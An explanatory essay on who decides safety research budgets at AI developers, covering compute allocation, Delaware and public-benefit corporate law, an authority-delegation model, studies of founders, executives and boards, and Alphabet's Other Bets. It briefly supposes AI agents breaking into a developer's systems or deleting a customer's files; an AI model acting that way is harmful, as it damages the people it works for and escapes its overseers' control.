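# Who should control safety research budgets at AI developers: founders, boards or executives

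## What a safety research budget is and who can decide it

AI developers are companies that build large AI models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write text and computer code or to carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet's Google DeepMind are among the best known. They all need compute, which is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that they use to train, test and run their models. Some compute goes to capability research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Some goes to safety research, which is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, to detect when they do not, or to limit the harm they can do.

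A developer's safety research budget is the compute, staff, money and schedule time it gives to safety research, though it may never write this down as one figure. Founders, directors and executives all have some claim to set the budget's size. Founders started the company and sometimes still control the shareholders' votes. The board of directors is legally responsible for managing the company. Executives, led by the chief executive, run it from day to day. One person can be founder, director and chief executive at once, which makes it harder to tell in which role they made a decision.

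### Compute, staff, money and time

Money is the easiest of the four resources to picture and, at the richest developers, probably the least scarce. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A developer can use money to hire staff, though this takes time.

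Time is a resource because a model earns nothing while it is being tested before release. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains commercially from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they can test it. A developer can also delay training. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had done so with a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

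Compute is usually the scarcest of the four. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and still could not meet customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the same prospectus. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

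A company with $131 billion in hand cannot simply buy more compute whenever it runs short, because it has to order capacity long before it arrives. Anthropic attributes part of its recent growth to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it generally pays more per unit for compute at short notice. The total is therefore close to fixed in any given quarter. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so chip time used for a safety experiment is unavailable to other users in the company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which a developer splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two.

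### Three classes of spending

A good deal of chip time goes to work that is both safety research and something else, so it helps to sort spending into three classes.

Some work serves only safety. In December 2023, an OpenAI team published experiments on whether a less powerful model could control a more powerful one. The question matters if AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, but no customer was waiting for the answer. At the other end of the range is capability work, such as a larger training run or research into models that keep learning after training.

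Some work serves both safety and the product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and is also much of the reason customers pay for the model. Monitoring serves both purposes too. Developers increasingly let AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, work on the developers' own systems, and someone has to watch what the agents do. A monitor that catches an agent breaking into a system will also catch ordinary faults that would annoy a customer. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic proposes to measure the monitoring of agents (how much of their activity it covers, how long a review takes and how often the agents' behaviour raises a flag) separately from the division of compute.

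A rough test for the first class is whether the company would still do the work if it cared only about sales. The test depends on the company's motives, and the company applies it to itself.

Two developers, or one developer on two occasions, can report very different totals without lying, depending on what they count. Suppose that of every 100 hours of chip time, a developer spends 5 on safety only, 20 on work that serves both safety and capability, 45 on capability only and 30 on running models for customers. If it counts only the first category, it spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety. If it also counts the shared work, the figure is 25 per cent. If it then excludes the customer hours from the total, arguing that they are not research, the figure is 25 out of 70, or about 36 per cent.

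The choice of total matters for the one recent figure that a developer has volunteered. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public should be able to see how developers allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was similar and the two categories roughly match, safety work took about 4 per cent of all the company's compute. Both percentages rely on Anthropic's own estimate for a single week.

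### The path of a request for compute

Developers do not publish their procedures for deciding requests from safety teams, such as one for a few thousand chips for two months. Anthropic's prospectus does not explain how the company divides its computing power. The most detailed accounts are about OpenAI, and they rest largely on people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

A safety team's first chance to get compute is the regular budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI reassessed its division of compute every quarter, and that a team that needed more between those meetings could ask for "flex" compute. Both kinds of request went to research management. In 2023, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI more capable than humans, with a public promise of 20 per cent of its compute. Kahn's sources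 said Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team that the company was turning down its flex requests. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others also took part in the decisions, so McGrew may not have been the one who insisted on the refusals.

In early 2026, OpenAI researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, often got either a refusal or too few credits to show whether their idea worked.

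The chief executive ranks above the research executives and can normally reverse any of their decisions, but can also refuse a team's request. The board ranks above the chief executive and can order that a team get its chips, but neither Kahn nor the Financial Times describes a request that reached the directors, or any formal appeal against an executive's refusal. A team could instead have a well-placed advocate. The Superalignment team had Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Kahn's sources thought he was the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute.

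Seniority does not always secure resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, asked for more compute and staff to work on models that learn continuously. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his appeals and that the matter ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, by then the chief scientist, who reportedly thought the company's existing approach more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the wider picture and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for the majority of the company's compute and investment. Tworek's project was capability research, so safety teams are not the only ones whose requests are rejected. Executives who are short of chips turn down many people. A refusal shows that they make the decision, but it is not by itself evidence that they hold safety in low regard.

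### What the law gives directors, executives and founders

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, as are many large American companies, so Delaware law is the usual starting point for working out who may decide what. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it. *The Delaware Way*, a guide published by the state, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. A board could therefore set the safety research budget itself, in as much detail as it chooses, or give the job to a committee of directors, which can exercise most of the board's powers. The charter could also give the decision to someone outside the board, since section 141(a) allows a charter to reassign the board's responsibilities.

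Executives act on delegated power, and their duties come from the company's bylaws or a board resolution. A chief executive divides compute among teams because the directors have left that decision to him or her, and they can take it back. The law makes it easy for directors to stay out of the decision, because it fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although Delaware's courts expect them to read those reports critically.

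Courts also will not intervene just because the split looks foolish. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware's judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. The rule applies even to decisions that turn out badly. A shareholder who thinks 6 per cent is too little or too much for safety ordinarily has no grounds to sue.

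Being a founder gives a person no legal power over the budget, but founders may own shares. According to the legal textbook at Open Casebook, stockholders have no right to run the business from day to day. They do elect the directors, and under section 141(k) the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director without giving a reason. If a company divides its directors into classes with staggered terms, stockholders need a cause to remove one unless the charter says otherwise.

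Super-voting shares can give a founder with a minority of the shares a majority of the shareholder votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with 15 per cent of the shares has 150 votes for every 85 held by others, or 64 per cent of the total. With *k* votes per founder's share, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares for a majority. With ten votes per share, that threshold is one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. These votes let the founder replace directors, but not order a research head to release chips. A founder who is also chief executive can do both, so the only people entitled to overrule such an order are directors whom the founder can replace.

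A charter can also separate voting power from investment by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Anthropic's founders hold a special Class F share, and Mowshowitz expects them to use it to largely run the company indefinitely. In 2024, Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic but, according to Israel, held no voting shares.

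### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only so far as this helps the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

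Being a public benefit corporation makes a limited difference to a safety research budget. The board can put compute into safety research that will never earn anything and defend the choice as part of its duty, but nobody can easily make it do so. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. An informed, disinterested decision meets their obligations to the company and its stockholders unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

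Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. A private public benefit corporation had taken money from two existing investors on terms that would raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The judge dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as confirming that such directors must balance the three interests even when they sell control of the company, and that an informed and disinterested board has wide protection when it does so. The plaintiffs' complaint was financial, however, and a claim that directors had underfunded the public benefit would test the balancing duty differently.

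Only stockholders could bring such a claim. While the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares, a holding worth $2 billion in a company worth $100 billion. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, a combined holding worth $2 million is enough. A listing would therefore let many more investors sue over the balance, but the same generous standard for directors would apply. The company must also send its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring this, and need not include a figure for safety research or make the statement public.

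### Formal and real authority

The law determines who has the right to decide, but someone else may decide in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more about the matter and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate the board, and that executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

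The division of compute fits this description well at board level. To overrule a quarterly split with any confidence, directors would need to know which experiments were denied compute and what the company might have learned from them. The executives who refused the requests and the researchers who made them know this, but the researchers have no regular way to reach the directors.

The idea that superiors approve proposals because they know too little to judge them fits less well one level down, where a chief scientist reviews research proposals. Pachocki had his own view of Tworek's approach, and it prevailed. At OpenAI, at least, a handful of senior research and technology executives seem to have held real authority over compute, because they understood the science well enough to judge requests and had the seniority to refuse them.

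Real authority can also come from how other people would react if someone used a formal right. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff. Kahn recounts that Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and other directors involved in it then left the board.

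### What outsiders can count

People outside a developer see little of its compute, so they have mostly counted safety staff. The best-known count appeared in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted. It cited an estimate by the London firm Glass.ai that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That was under 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

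Olson had asked the companies first, and they declined to give numbers. Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for staff doing safety-related work. It counted people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts, which would tend to raise the total. But public profiles are incomplete, and Olson accepted that the search had probably missed some relevant staff at each firm.

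OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that safety work ran through all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI. Counting staff raises the same problem as classifying the middle class of spending on chips. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions counts as safety staff under one definition and product staff under another, and nobody outside the company can say how many such engineers there are without its own list.

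A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers only technical safety research and counts the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers across the field, including universities and non-profits, with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's total, excluding the 119 at Anthropic, is 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. The counts are from different years, but a year or so of growth is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

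Even a perfect headcount would not show how many chips a safety team gets, and chips are what safety teams most often say they lack. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and by most of the accounts that Kahn gathered, its problem was a shortage of chips. To check how a developer divides its chips, an outsider needs access to internal records and permission to write about them. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received an early form of such access for a related subject. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the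 evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers to move faster.

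## What studies of other companies show about who funds risky research

AI developers reveal little about how they divide compute, so much of the evidence on who funds research well comes from other companies. Economists have asked how managers treat research budgets when profits fall short, whether founders invest more than the executives who replace them, and what happens to research when a board becomes more independent. They also have a theory of when a superior should let a subordinate decide. These findings apply only partly to safety research, because almost all of this work concerns research that may earn the company money, and much safety research will not.

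### A model of who should choose

Aghion and Tirole base their distinction between formal and real authority on a mathematical model. In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The two could be a board and its managers, or a chief executive and a division head. Here the subordinate is a researcher.

The superior and the researcher face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that neither person would pick a project blindly. The superior's favourite project would bring the superior a profit *B*, and the researcher's favourite would bring the researcher a private benefit *b*, such as new skills or a chance to show ability. On average, the superior gets α*B* from the researcher's favourite, and the researcher gets β*b* from the superior's. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two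 people's interests agree more.

The superior and the researcher can both work to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, which takes *g*(*E*) in time and effort, and the researcher succeeds with probability *e*, which takes *h*(*e*).

Suppose the superior has the right to decide. A superior who knows the payoffs picks the project that suits the superior best. A superior who does not know them accepts the researcher's recommendation, if there is one. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. On average, the two receive:

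- Superior: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)
- Researcher: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *h*(*e*)

If the researcher has the right to decide instead, the superior's view matters only when the researcher has found nothing:

- Superior: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*)
- Researcher: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *h*(*e*)

A researcher who has the right to decide works harder. When a superior has that right, effort benefits the researcher only if the superior knows nothing, so the return on a little more effort is (1 − *E*)*b*. When the researcher has it, the return is (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is larger whenever β is below 1. The superior gives up some control in exchange for this effort and has less reason to investigate.

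### A worked example

In this example, *B* is 100, the superior knows the payoffs half the time, and delegation raises the researcher's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. (The model gives exactly these chances of success if the researcher's cost of effort is *be*²/2 and β is 0.6.) For simplicity, the superior's knowledge comes from experience, so *E* stays at 0.5 whoever decides. The superior's own cost is also the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison.

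If the superior decides, the superior's payoff is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × α × 100, or 50 + 25α. If the researcher decides, the superior's payoff is 0.7 × α × 100 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15 + 70α.

| How far the researcher's favourite suits the superior (α) | Superior's payoff if the superior decides | Superior's payoff if the researcher decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| 0.7 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
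| 0.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

The superior gains from delegating only if α is above 35/45, or about 0.78. The extra effort is worth 10α to the superior. But in 35 cases out of 100, both people know the payoffs and the researcher's favourite replaces the superior's, so the superior loses 35(1 − α). The superior gains 9 and loses 3.5 at α = 0.9, but gains 5 and loses 17.5 at α = 0.5.

The model covers the choice of a project, but a safety research budget involves choosing both which experiments to run and how many chips safety should get. An executive and a safety researcher probably agree fairly well on which of two safety experiments is better, since both want the one more likely to work. They agree much less on the number of chips, because other teams want them too. Aghion and Tirole expect companies to delegate decisions that mainly affect one division and to keep central control over those that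 strongly affect others. By this reasoning, executives have good reason to let safety researchers choose their own experiments, but less reason to let them set the total. However, the model shows only which arrangement is best for the superior, in this case the executive. Whether it is also best for anyone else depends on what the executive wants.

If the superior is instead a board that knows the payoffs only one time in ten, and the cost of effort is the same, the researcher succeeds with probability 0.9 without the right to decide and 0.94 with it. Delegation then raises the board's payoff by 2.3 when α is 0.9 and lowers it by 2.9 when α is 0.5, much less than the 5.5 and 12.5 in the table. Formal delegation changes little because a board that knows so little mostly approves whatever it receives. It matters more who can put a proposal before the directors, which the safety team at OpenAI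 apparently could not do.

The right to decide also affects whether a researcher shares early information that would help a superior investigate. A researcher with that right always gains by sharing, because a better-informed superior can suggest something useful when the researcher has found nothing. A researcher without it gains only if β is greater than *e*. In the example, β is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5, so the researcher shares the information. If β were 0.4, the researcher would do better to withhold it. If an executive controls the safety budget, the researchers who trust that executive least may therefore share the least information.

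Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later, but only by taking a loss. If that loss is 20, the superior will accept any choice that is less than 20 worse than their own favourite. A safety team with this kind of budget could begin its experiments at once, and executives would have reason to interfere only when a lot was at stake.

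### What executives do with research money

Executives usually have authority over research spending, and many admit they would cut it to make a quarter's results look better. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 American firms and interviewed others. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Of those who answered, 79.9 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3 per cent would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 7.9 per cent would change their accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot readily challenge an ordinary business decision.

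Technology firms were more willing to cut than other firms, at 90.0 per cent against 78.8 per cent. The survey also described a project that would return 16 per cent a year to a company with a 12 per cent cost of capital. On average, executives put the chance that their company would go ahead at 80 per cent if it would still meet analysts' forecast for the quarter, and at 59 per cent if the project would make it miss. At technology firms, the average chance of going ahead despite a miss was 51 per cent.

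The survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked hypothetical questions, and only about one in ten of the executives approached replied. Its main question grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so the answers don't show how many companies would cut research first. The survey was done soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting a project than to adjusting the accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal think the true figures may be higher, because few people volunteer that they destroy value.

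Anthropic will soon face this kind of quarterly scrutiny, when it sells shares to the public. Staying private may not have removed the temptation to cut research, since 86.4 per cent of private firms in the survey said they would cut discretionary spending too, though the sample included only 46 of them. Losses seem to matter more than being publicly listed, as about 71 per cent of unprofitable firms would delay a project, compared with 51 per cent of profitable ones. Firms that gave analysts a lot of guidance about future earnings were also less likely to accept a project that would make them miss the forecast, at 56 per cent against 64 per cent for firms that gave little. A newly listed developer could decline to give such guidance, though the survey cannot show that this would protect its research.

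Pressure on earnings explains why executives cut research, but not how they divide the remaining money. To study how companies make such decisions, Graham, Harvey and Puri surveyed about 10,700 American chief executives in 2006 and received 1,180 replies, which they analysed in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (2015). They asked who had the most say over five kinds of decision, on a scale from 1 (the chief executive alone) to 7 (others entirely). For mergers and acquisitions, 46.5 per cent answered 1 or 2. Chief executives shared decisions most when they needed the most information from subordinates, as they did for investment and for dividing capital among divisions. They also delegated more in large or complex firms. Both results fit Aghion and Tirole's account of when real authority passes to subordinates.

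The chief executives also rated how important various factors were when they divided capital among divisions. The top factor was a project's ranking by net present value (the value today of its expected future cash minus its cost), which 78.6 per cent called important. Next came the divisional manager's reputation for delivering on earlier projects (71.3 per cent) and the manager's confidence in the project (68.8 per cent). Senior management's "gut feel" was important to 48.2 per cent. Only 9.5 per cent said corporate politics was important, compared with 23.3 per cent of finance chiefs in a parallel survey.

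Safety research would do badly under the first two of these criteria. Work that serves only safety brings in no cash, so it ranks last by net present value unless someone estimates the value of the losses it might prevent. A safety team also finds it hard to build a reputation for delivering, because the accidents it prevents leave no record. It may need to rely on someone else's reputation, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did with Sutskever's.

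The firms in this survey were much smaller than the leading AI developers, with median sales of $62 million a year, and 88 per cent were private. The replies cover a single point in time, and Graham, Harvey and Puri say they cannot establish causes. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2022), a later survey of finance chiefs, supports some of the earlier survey's findings. The newer survey found that top managers rely heavily on non-financial information when they make funding decisions, and that substantial parts of the capital budget do not need their approval. Its firms also leaned towards a fairly even split among divisions, whereas only 6.9 per cent of the American chief executives in 2006 called an even balance important. If developers worked this way, a safety team might get a modest regular share without having to win an argument for it. OpenAI's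 refusals of extra compute suggest that a team could still find it hard to get more than that.

### Founders who stay in charge

Founders appear to spend more on research than the executives who succeed them. Fahlenbrach's *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) covers 2,327 large American listed firms between 1992 and 2002, 361 of which had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. When he compared the same firm under its founder and under a successor, research and development spending was higher under the founder by 1.2 percentage points of the firm's assets, or about 23 per cent of the sample average of 5.3 per cent. Spending on buildings and equipment was 38 per cent higher.

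A founder may stay because the company has good prospects, and the same prospects may justify more research. Fahlenbrach tried to correct for this with two facts that help predict whether a founder is still in charge: whether the company bore a founder's name when it first sold shares, and whether it was incorporated before 1940, in which case the founder was almost certainly dead. With these, the estimated effect on research rose to between 1.7 and 5.4 points, depending on the method. But companies incorporated before 1940 are also old, and old companies may do less research whoever runs them. The comparison within firms has a similar weakness, since a company is always younger under its founder than under the successor. The smaller estimate of 1.2 points is probably safer, but it too may partly reflect the company's age.

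The extra spending does not seem to have been wasted. An investor who held equal amounts of the founder-led firms' shares from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3 per cent a year, or by 4.4 per cent after adjusting for many other features of the firms. But this was an unusually good decade for new technology companies, and Fahlenbrach himself cites work by Jayaraman, Khorana and colleagues on 47 founder-led firms between 1980 and 1991 that found no overall effect on share returns. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) describes considerable disagreement in the later literature and lists several studies in which founders harmed performance, including one by Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017). *Innovation in founder run firms* also calls the findings mixed, but notes that relatively recent studies tend to find a premium for founder-led firms.

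None of this shows that super-voting shares lead to more research. Fahlenbrach compares chief executives regardless of how many votes they have. He offers several reasons why founders might invest more: they are harder to dismiss, they often see the company as their life's work, and they may cope better with uncertainty. Super-voting shares would strengthen only the first. Owning a larger part of the company does not seem to be the explanation. In two of his three analyses, firms whose chief executives owned more shares did slightly less research, and in the third there was no clear difference. The survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal also found little difference between firms with high and low insider ownership in their readiness to cut discretionary spending (80.2 and 78.5 per cent).

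Fahlenbrach also counts all research together. If his result applies to AI developers, we would expect a founder to spend more on research and data centres, but the result doesn't show how the founder would split the chips between capability and safety. All of the extra 1.2 points could go to capability research.

### Boards

The evidence suggests that independent boards get more output from researchers without getting more breakthroughs, although independent directors might be expected to protect long-term research from executives who want to meet a target. *Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) examines American firms that changes in regulation pushed towards independent boards. This is a better test than comparing firms that chose their boards freely, because firms' research prospects did not cause the rule changes. Firms that moved to independent boards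 obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often in total. But they concentrated on familiar and crowded areas of technology, and the extra citations went mainly to incremental patents in the middle of the citation range.

A similar board at an AI developer might favour safety work that yields regular, visible results, such as testing models before release or monitoring agents. It might be less comfortable with research into controlling AI systems more capable than people, which could produce nothing for years. This is an extrapolation from patents, which are a poor measure of safety research because developers publish much of it or keep it secret.

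Independence rules also don't specify who picks the directors. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* studies co-opted directors, who joined a board after the current chief executive took office and may feel some loyalty to them. At a typical firm, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The association came mainly from co-opted directors who also counted as independent. A chief executive who feels safe from dismissal may be more willing to back uncertain work, though success in research could also keep a chief executive in office long enough for most of the board to be replaced.

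*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes clean evidence about the average effect of requiring independent boards as "limited and contested". Sarbanes-Oxley is a 2002 US law that tightened the rules on company boards and accounts. Many other things changed at the same time, including accounting controls and the stock market, so even studies that rely on changes in regulation may credit boards with effects that had other causes.

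### When the benefit falls on other people

The studies of founders and boards measure willingness to spend now on research that may profit the company later. Safety research can also profit the company, but much of its benefit goes to people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders, so a decision-maker who takes risks and waits patiently for returns can still give safety too little money.

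Suppose a developer has $10 million of compute to spare. It could fund a capability project with a 20 per cent chance of earning $100 million, which is worth $20 million on average. A nervous executive might refuse because the project will probably fail, while a bold founder would fund it. The developer could instead fund a safety project that would remove a 10 per cent chance of an accident. The accident would do $300 million of harm, of which the company would bear $30 million and other people the rest. The safety project is therefore worth $30 million to everyone, three times its cost, but only $3 million to the company. If the founder and the executive count only the company's gains and losses, both will turn it down.

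A taste for risk can also make a funder less willing to pay for the safety project. The project works like insurance against a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 million. People who dislike risk will pay more than the expected loss of $3 million for that protection, while people who enjoy risk will pay less. But safety research can itself fail, and a funder who tolerates failure is more likely to try it. Which effect is larger will vary with the project, so Fahlenbrach's result is not clear support for putting founders in charge of safety.

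The usual reply is that safety failures also hurt the company. Customers leave, staff resign, people sue, and governments may restrict what the company can sell. In the example, the project pays for itself once the company's own loss from the accident reaches $100 million, or a third of the total harm. If the company would lose $120 million, the project is worth $12 million to it, and a developer that cares only about profit should fund it. This reply is convincing for much everyday safety work. If an AI agent deletes a business customer's files, the customer can stop paying, so the developer has a strong reason to prevent it.

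The studies of managers and founders apply again within that range. An executive who thinks there is only a 50% chance they will still be at the company when the accident happens may count the $12 million as $6 million and refuse to spend the $10 million. A founder who expects to stay would count the full $12 million. A manager trying to meet a quarterly target may also refuse, because the spending would reduce this quarter's results and the accident might be years away.

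The reply is weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would do $30 billion of harm. Preventing it is worth $30 million to everyone together. But if the company is worth $2 billion, its owners can lose at most that much, so prevention is worth at most $2 million to them. The leading developers are worth far more, so the limit matters for them only in a catastrophe, but some safety research, including the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is meant to prevent catastrophes. A company also captures less of the benefit when its team publishes its methods, since competitors can then use them without paying.

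Aghion and Tirole point out that a manager's favourite projects are likely to suit the firm badly when they have large effects on other divisions. The same reasoning applies when the public is the superior and the developer is the subordinate. Where most of the harm would fall outside the company, α is low, and the public would do better to keep the right to decide, or to give it to someone who weighs harm to outsiders. However, a public authority or an outside trustee would probably be like the board that knows the payoffs one time in ten. It would end up approving most of what the company proposed unless it could also see the requests that executives had refused.

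## Alphabet and Meta: founders with voting control

At Alphabet and Meta, no investor or outside trustee can overrule the founders on spending, because the founders hold most of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent at Meta. Investors who dislike the founders' choices can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot replace the directors.

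Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive, so he can set any budget himself. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but kept their seats on Alphabet's board. Sundar Pichai has been chief executive of both Google and Alphabet since then, so the founders now influence budgets only when they choose to step in.

Neither company publishes what it spends on safety research. Most of the evidence about their founders concerns other work that was unlikely to make money soon, such as internet balloons, virtual reality and basic research. This evidence is still useful because safety teams also need money and time for work that may never earn anything.

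### Ruth Porat and the Other Bets

Before Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin wrote to investors that the company might "place smaller bets in areas that seem very speculative or even strange". Over the next decade, Google paid for self-driving cars, home broadband, computerised glasses and balloons that would beam the internet to remote places. Typically, an engineer with an idea won the support of Page or Brin and received vast resources with little oversight, according to EghtesadOnline's *Google Makes So Much Money, It Never Had to Worry* (2016), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

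Investors complained that Google was spending too much on high-risk projects, as R&D World recounts, but they could not see how much. Ruth Porat, who became chief financial officer in May 2015, later told Lashinsky (2017, *Overseeing Google's 'Reasonably Sized' Other Bets*) that investors had imagined losses of $10 billion or $11 billion a year. In August 2015, Page announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which would report Google's results separately from those of the experimental businesses, now called Other Bets. The Other Bets lost about $3.6 billion in 2015, roughly twice the previous year's loss but about a third of what investors had feared.

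Porat had come from Morgan Stanley with a mandate to bring discipline. She introduced strict budgets and, according to people familiar with the company, made the Other Bets pay for the Google services they used. Some projects that had expected to take ten years or more had to show a path to profit in half that time. X, the laboratory where many of these projects began, also tightened its rules. Its head, Astro Teller, required project leaders to have a working prototype and a credible business case. X also paid bonuses to executives who ended their own projects before costs got out of control.

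Several businesses shrank or closed. Google had bought Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, for $3.2 billion, and two people close to Nest said it initially had permission to lose up to $500 million a year for five years. Another person disputed that figure. Nest's chief executive, Tony Fadell, left in June 2016, and people familiar with his thinking said he blamed Porat's budget limits. That October, Google Fiber, the broadband business that Brin had helped to start, laid off about 130 people and stopped expanding in eight cities. Its chief executive, Craig Barratt, resigned the same day. Teller disbanded the robotics division, and Alphabet put the division's largest part, Boston Dynamics, up for sale. SoftBank agreed to buy it in 2017.

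Chris Urmson, who led the self-driving car project, and David Vos, who led the drone project, also left in 2016. Fortune (2016) noted reports linking Porat's cost controls to the departures of Bill Maris, who ran Google's venture capital arm, and Jeff Huber, who had helped create X. But these departures may have had other causes, and some of the self-driving engineers had left to start a competitor.

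Porat could make these cuts because Page let her. One former senior executive told Bloomberg that Porat killed whatever Page was not excited about. A committee of Porat, Page, Brin, executive chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond decided whether to approve or end each large project. With two seats on the committee and a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes, the founders could have saved any project they both wanted. There is no sign that they used or needed their shareholder votes in these disputes.

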